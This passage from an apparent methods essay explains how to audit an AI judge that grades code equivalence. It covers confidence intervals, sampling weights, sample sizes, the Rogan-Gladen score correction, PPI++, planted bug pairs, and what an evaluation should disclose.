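| Changed from something else to input or error handling | 0 |

The auditor confirmed 48 of 50 verdicts (96%) on the distinction that mattered, and 82% of the exact labels. The simplest 95% interval for the first figure, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would run from 91% to an impossible 101%. The Wilson interval works better near 0% and 100%:

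(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.96, n = 50 and z = 1.96, this comes to 0.927 ± 0.062, or about 87% to 99%. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for any mistakes by the judge that the auditor missed after reading its reasons.

In both errors, the judge marked a change in input or error handling where the auditor marked something else. The judge may therefore overcount such changes, but this is weak evidence, because two errors would go in the same direction half the time if both directions were equally likely.

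The 96% also doesn't measure how well the judge separates equivalent code from different code. The labels outside input and error handling include "equivalent" as well as changed return values and side effects, so a verdict would still have counted as confirmed if the auditor had changed it from "external effects" to "equivalent".

### Why oversampling changes the error rate

The 96% applies only to the 50 sampled labels, and the rate for all 2,517 of the judge's labels may differ. The auditor overturned 2 of the 28 labels for input or error handling (7%) and none of the other 22. The estimated error rate for the full set would be about 2% (0.30 × 7%) if input and error handling labels made up 30% of it, and about 6% if they made up 80%. A proper estimate would weight the error rate for each of the ten label types by how common that type is.

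Leaving out the sampling weights can reverse the conclusion about an equivalence judge. Suppose a judge has graded 1,000 pairs and reviewers check 25 verdicts of each kind.

| Judge's verdict | Total | Checked | Wrong among those checked | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 900 | 25 | 1 | 36 |
| Different | 100 | 25 | 5 | 20 |

Each "equivalent" verdict in the sample stands for 36 verdicts, and each "different" verdict stands for 4. With these weights, an estimated 5.6% of all 1,000 verdicts are wrong, compared with 12% of the sample. The weighted value of s is 864/884, or 0.98, and that of c is 80/116, or 0.69, so the judge is lenient. Without weights, s would be 24/29, or 0.83, and c would be 20/21, or 0.95, which would make the judge look strict.

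The estimate of c also depends heavily on a single error. If the reviewers had found two wrong "equivalent" verdicts instead of one, the estimate would be 0.53. When most verdicts are "equivalent", an audit needs to check many of them to estimate c well.

### How many verdicts to check

Finding no errors doesn't mean that the judge makes none. If its true error rate is e, the chance that n randomly chosen verdicts are all correct is

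(1 − e)^n

If a hand check of n verdicts finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the judge's error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A judge with no errors in 50 checked verdicts could therefore still be wrong about 6% of the time.

| Verdicts checked | Highest plausible error rate if none are wrong | 95% interval if 4% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
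| 100 | 3.0% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.3% to 6.9% |

Comparing coding models requires far more hand-checked verdicts. CodeThread's 50 amount to 12 or 13 for each model, and even if all 12 were correct, that would be compatible with an error rate of 22%. An audit of this size can reveal that a judge is wrong most of the time, but not whether it treats one model worse than another.

In the earlier example, the judge rejected 95% of model A's broken code but only 75% of model B's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an audit needs about 50 truly different pairs from each model. If 30% of each model's outputs are broken, the audit would need to sample about 160 outputs per model at random. At 15 minutes per output, each of the two reviewers would spend 80 hours on the two models.

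### Errors that a partial audit leaves out

Evaluators can save time by checking only the "equivalent" verdicts, since those give models credit. In the invented example of 200 pairs, the judge called 120 pairs equivalent and 80 different. Someone who read only the 120 would find all 30 false equivalences and learn that a quarter of the accepted code is broken. But they would miss the 10 false differences and couldn't calculate s or c, because both depend on how many of the other 80 pairs are truly different. Checking only the "different" verdicts would miss the false equivalences.

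Another shortcut is to check only disputed verdicts, such as those where two judges disagree. This finds errors quickly but misses any that both judges make.

Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026), in *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, examined disagreements in this way when they compared two models with human reviewers of refactorings. They gave 146 pairs of Java code to ChatGPT 5-mini and Llama 4 Scout, each pair showing the code before and after a developer had extracted a method or renamed a variable. The models judged which version was clearer and easier to maintain, not whether the two versions did the same thing.

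The researchers kept only refactorings that two human reviewers considered correct, and they counted the refactored version as the human choice every time. ChatGPT agreed with that choice in 91.8% of cases and Llama in 82.9%. The refactored code always came second, so a model that picked the second version every time without reading either would have scored 100%. The original was never the right answer, so the study measures only how often the models failed to choose the refactored version.

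Four researchers then studied the 33 pairs on which at least one model disagreed with the human choice. Most often, the models had ignored code outside the snippet. The researchers didn't check whether the models had agreed with the human choice by luck on the other 113 pairs. The reported kappa of 0.73 between the two models is wrong. The models gave the same answer on 78.8% of the pairs, but the published counts imply that they would agree on 76.6% by chance, which makes kappa about 0.09.

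### When the reference label is wrong

An audit should also check the labels used to score the judge. Sun and colleagues classified 72 of o4-mini's apparent errors on PolyHuman and found that the judge was right in 17 of them. In four cases, it had correctly identified a difference in behaviour between two programs that the benchmark treated as equivalent. The other 13 came from contest problems with several valid outputs. If a problem accepts any shortest route, for example, two programs can print different routes and both pass, even though they aren't functionally equivalent.

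In all 17, the judge had answered "different" for a pair labelled equivalent. These cases make up nearly half of the 35 apparent false differences among the 900 pairs Sun and colleagues tested. Leaving them out lowers the rate of false differences from 9.7% to 5.2%, so trusting the labels would have made the judge seem almost twice as likely to reject equivalent code as it was.

The share of wrong labels in PolyHuman is much lower than 17 in 72, because the researchers read only cases where the judge and the label disagreed. The 17 wrong labels are 1.9% of the 900 pairs, but this is a minimum. If a label is wrong and the judge makes the same mistake, the verdict looks correct and nobody checks it. Classifying the cases also involved judgement. A second author checked every case, but Sun and colleagues didn't calculate how often the two authors agreed.

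Weak tests can also produce wrong labels. Before using the 230 Java problems in the CoderEval benchmark, Crupi and colleagues checked each problem's tests. In 20 problems, the reference solution failed its own test suite. In another 26, the test suite accepted a function that did nothing or only returned a default such as `null`. Reviewers should therefore be free to overrule the tests as well as the judge.

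### Correcting a model's score

With estimates of s and c, evaluators can work backwards from the reported score to the true one. The reported score is (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)p, where p is the true share of equivalent outputs. Subtracting 1 − c and dividing by s + c − 1 gives an estimate of p:

corrected score = (reported score + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

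Model B had a reported score of 74%, with s = 0.95 and c = 0.75. Its corrected score is

(0.74 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.49 / 0.70 = 0.70

Model A's reported score was 68%, with s and c both 0.95. Its corrected score is 0.63/0.90, or 0.70 as well, so the two models are equally good. The correction works only because each model has its own estimate of c. Using the average c of 0.85 for both would widen the false gap between them from 6 points to 7.5.

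Because s and c are estimates, their uncertainty carries over to the corrected score. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 of B's outputs, and reviewers label a random sample of 200 more. The judge accepted 133 of the 140 outputs the reviewers found sound and rejected 45 of the 60 they found broken. The margin of error is about 3 points for the raw score of 74% and about 7 points for the corrected score of 70%. Most of the uncertainty in the corrected score comes from the 200 labelled outputs, so grading more outputs with the judge would reduce it only a little. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected score and a method for choosing which kinds of example to label to make that interval as short as possible.

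Resampling is another way to carry the uncertainty over into the corrected score. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers drew 10,000 random variations of these two rates and of the set of 82 papers, corrected the score each time, and reported the range containing the middle 95% of results. In a code evaluation, tasks would take the place of papers. The method assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all 65,704 pairs in the study.

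*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s + c − 1 is small. For o4-mini on the hardest PolyHuman problems, s + c − 1 was only about 0.21, so a random error of one point in the reported score would shift the corrected score by almost five points. The formula can give a corrected score below 0% or above 100% if the estimates of s and c are far enough off.

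The paper also describes a method called PPI++, which doesn't use s or c. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust for an unusual sample:

estimate = share of audited outputs that are sound + λ × (judge's acceptance rate on the other outputs − its rate on the audited ones)

If the judge accepts 74% of the other outputs but only 72% of the audited ones, the audited outputs were probably a little worse than usual, so the estimate rises slightly. The weight λ sets the size of this adjustment, and evaluators choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible.

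In the example with 200 labels, the margin of error is about 5 points for PPI++, 6 for the human labels alone, and 7 for the corrected score. PPI++ is therefore the better choice if reviewers have labelled a random sample of each model's outputs. The correction formula is useful when the labelled pairs contain a different mix of sound and broken code from the outputs being scored. It also allows one set of labels to be used for several models, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them, which is often what the audit is meant to check.

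### Planted pairs

Pairs with known answers take much less work to make than hand labels. Crupi and colleagues made such pairs from 332 Java and Python functions that had passed their tests and that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had judged correct. They used a program to plant a bug in each function, and they edited each original by hand without changing what it did, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. A model that judged the original by what the code does should reject the buggy version and accept the hand-edited one.

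Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions. GPT-4 had accepted every original, but it accepted only 79% of the harmless Java edits and 64% of the Python ones. A few hundred planted pairs were therefore enough to show that harmless edits could reverse its positive verdicts.

But planted bugs can make a judge look much better than it is. Among the study's ordinary functions, most of them written by models, GPT-4 accepted 50% of the Java functions that failed their tests and 35% of the Python ones. For Java, c was about 0.9 on planted bugs and 0.5 on real ones. Part of the difference arises because bugs were planted only in functions that both models had already judged correctly. Real failures also had causes that a small edit doesn't reproduce, such as a missing call to code elsewhere in the project. These models are old, and they compared code with a description, not a reference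 version, but planted bugs may be easier for newer judges too.

Planted pairs are therefore better for detecting a bad judge than for correcting scores. Evaluators can rerun them whenever the prompt or the judge model changes, but the values of s and c in a corrected score should come from real outputs.

### What to disclose

A reader needs enough detail to recalculate the error rates and judge how independent the reviewers were. An evaluation that relies on an equivalence judge should publish:

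- the judge's exact version, settings and prompt, including the standard of equivalence
- how the evaluators drew the sample, with the total number of verdicts of each kind and the number checked, for each evaluated model
- who the reviewers were, whether they could run the code or search the repository, and whether they saw the verdict or the judge's reasons before labelling
- how often the reviewers disagreed at first, who settled the disagreements, and how many pairs nobody could decide
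- a table of verdicts against final labels for each evaluated model, along with any test results or reference labels that the reviewers overruled
- each model's raw and corrected scores, with intervals that include the uncertainty in s and c
- the results on planted pairs, separately from those on real outputs
- the audited pairs themselves, with the verdicts and labels, so that other people can check them
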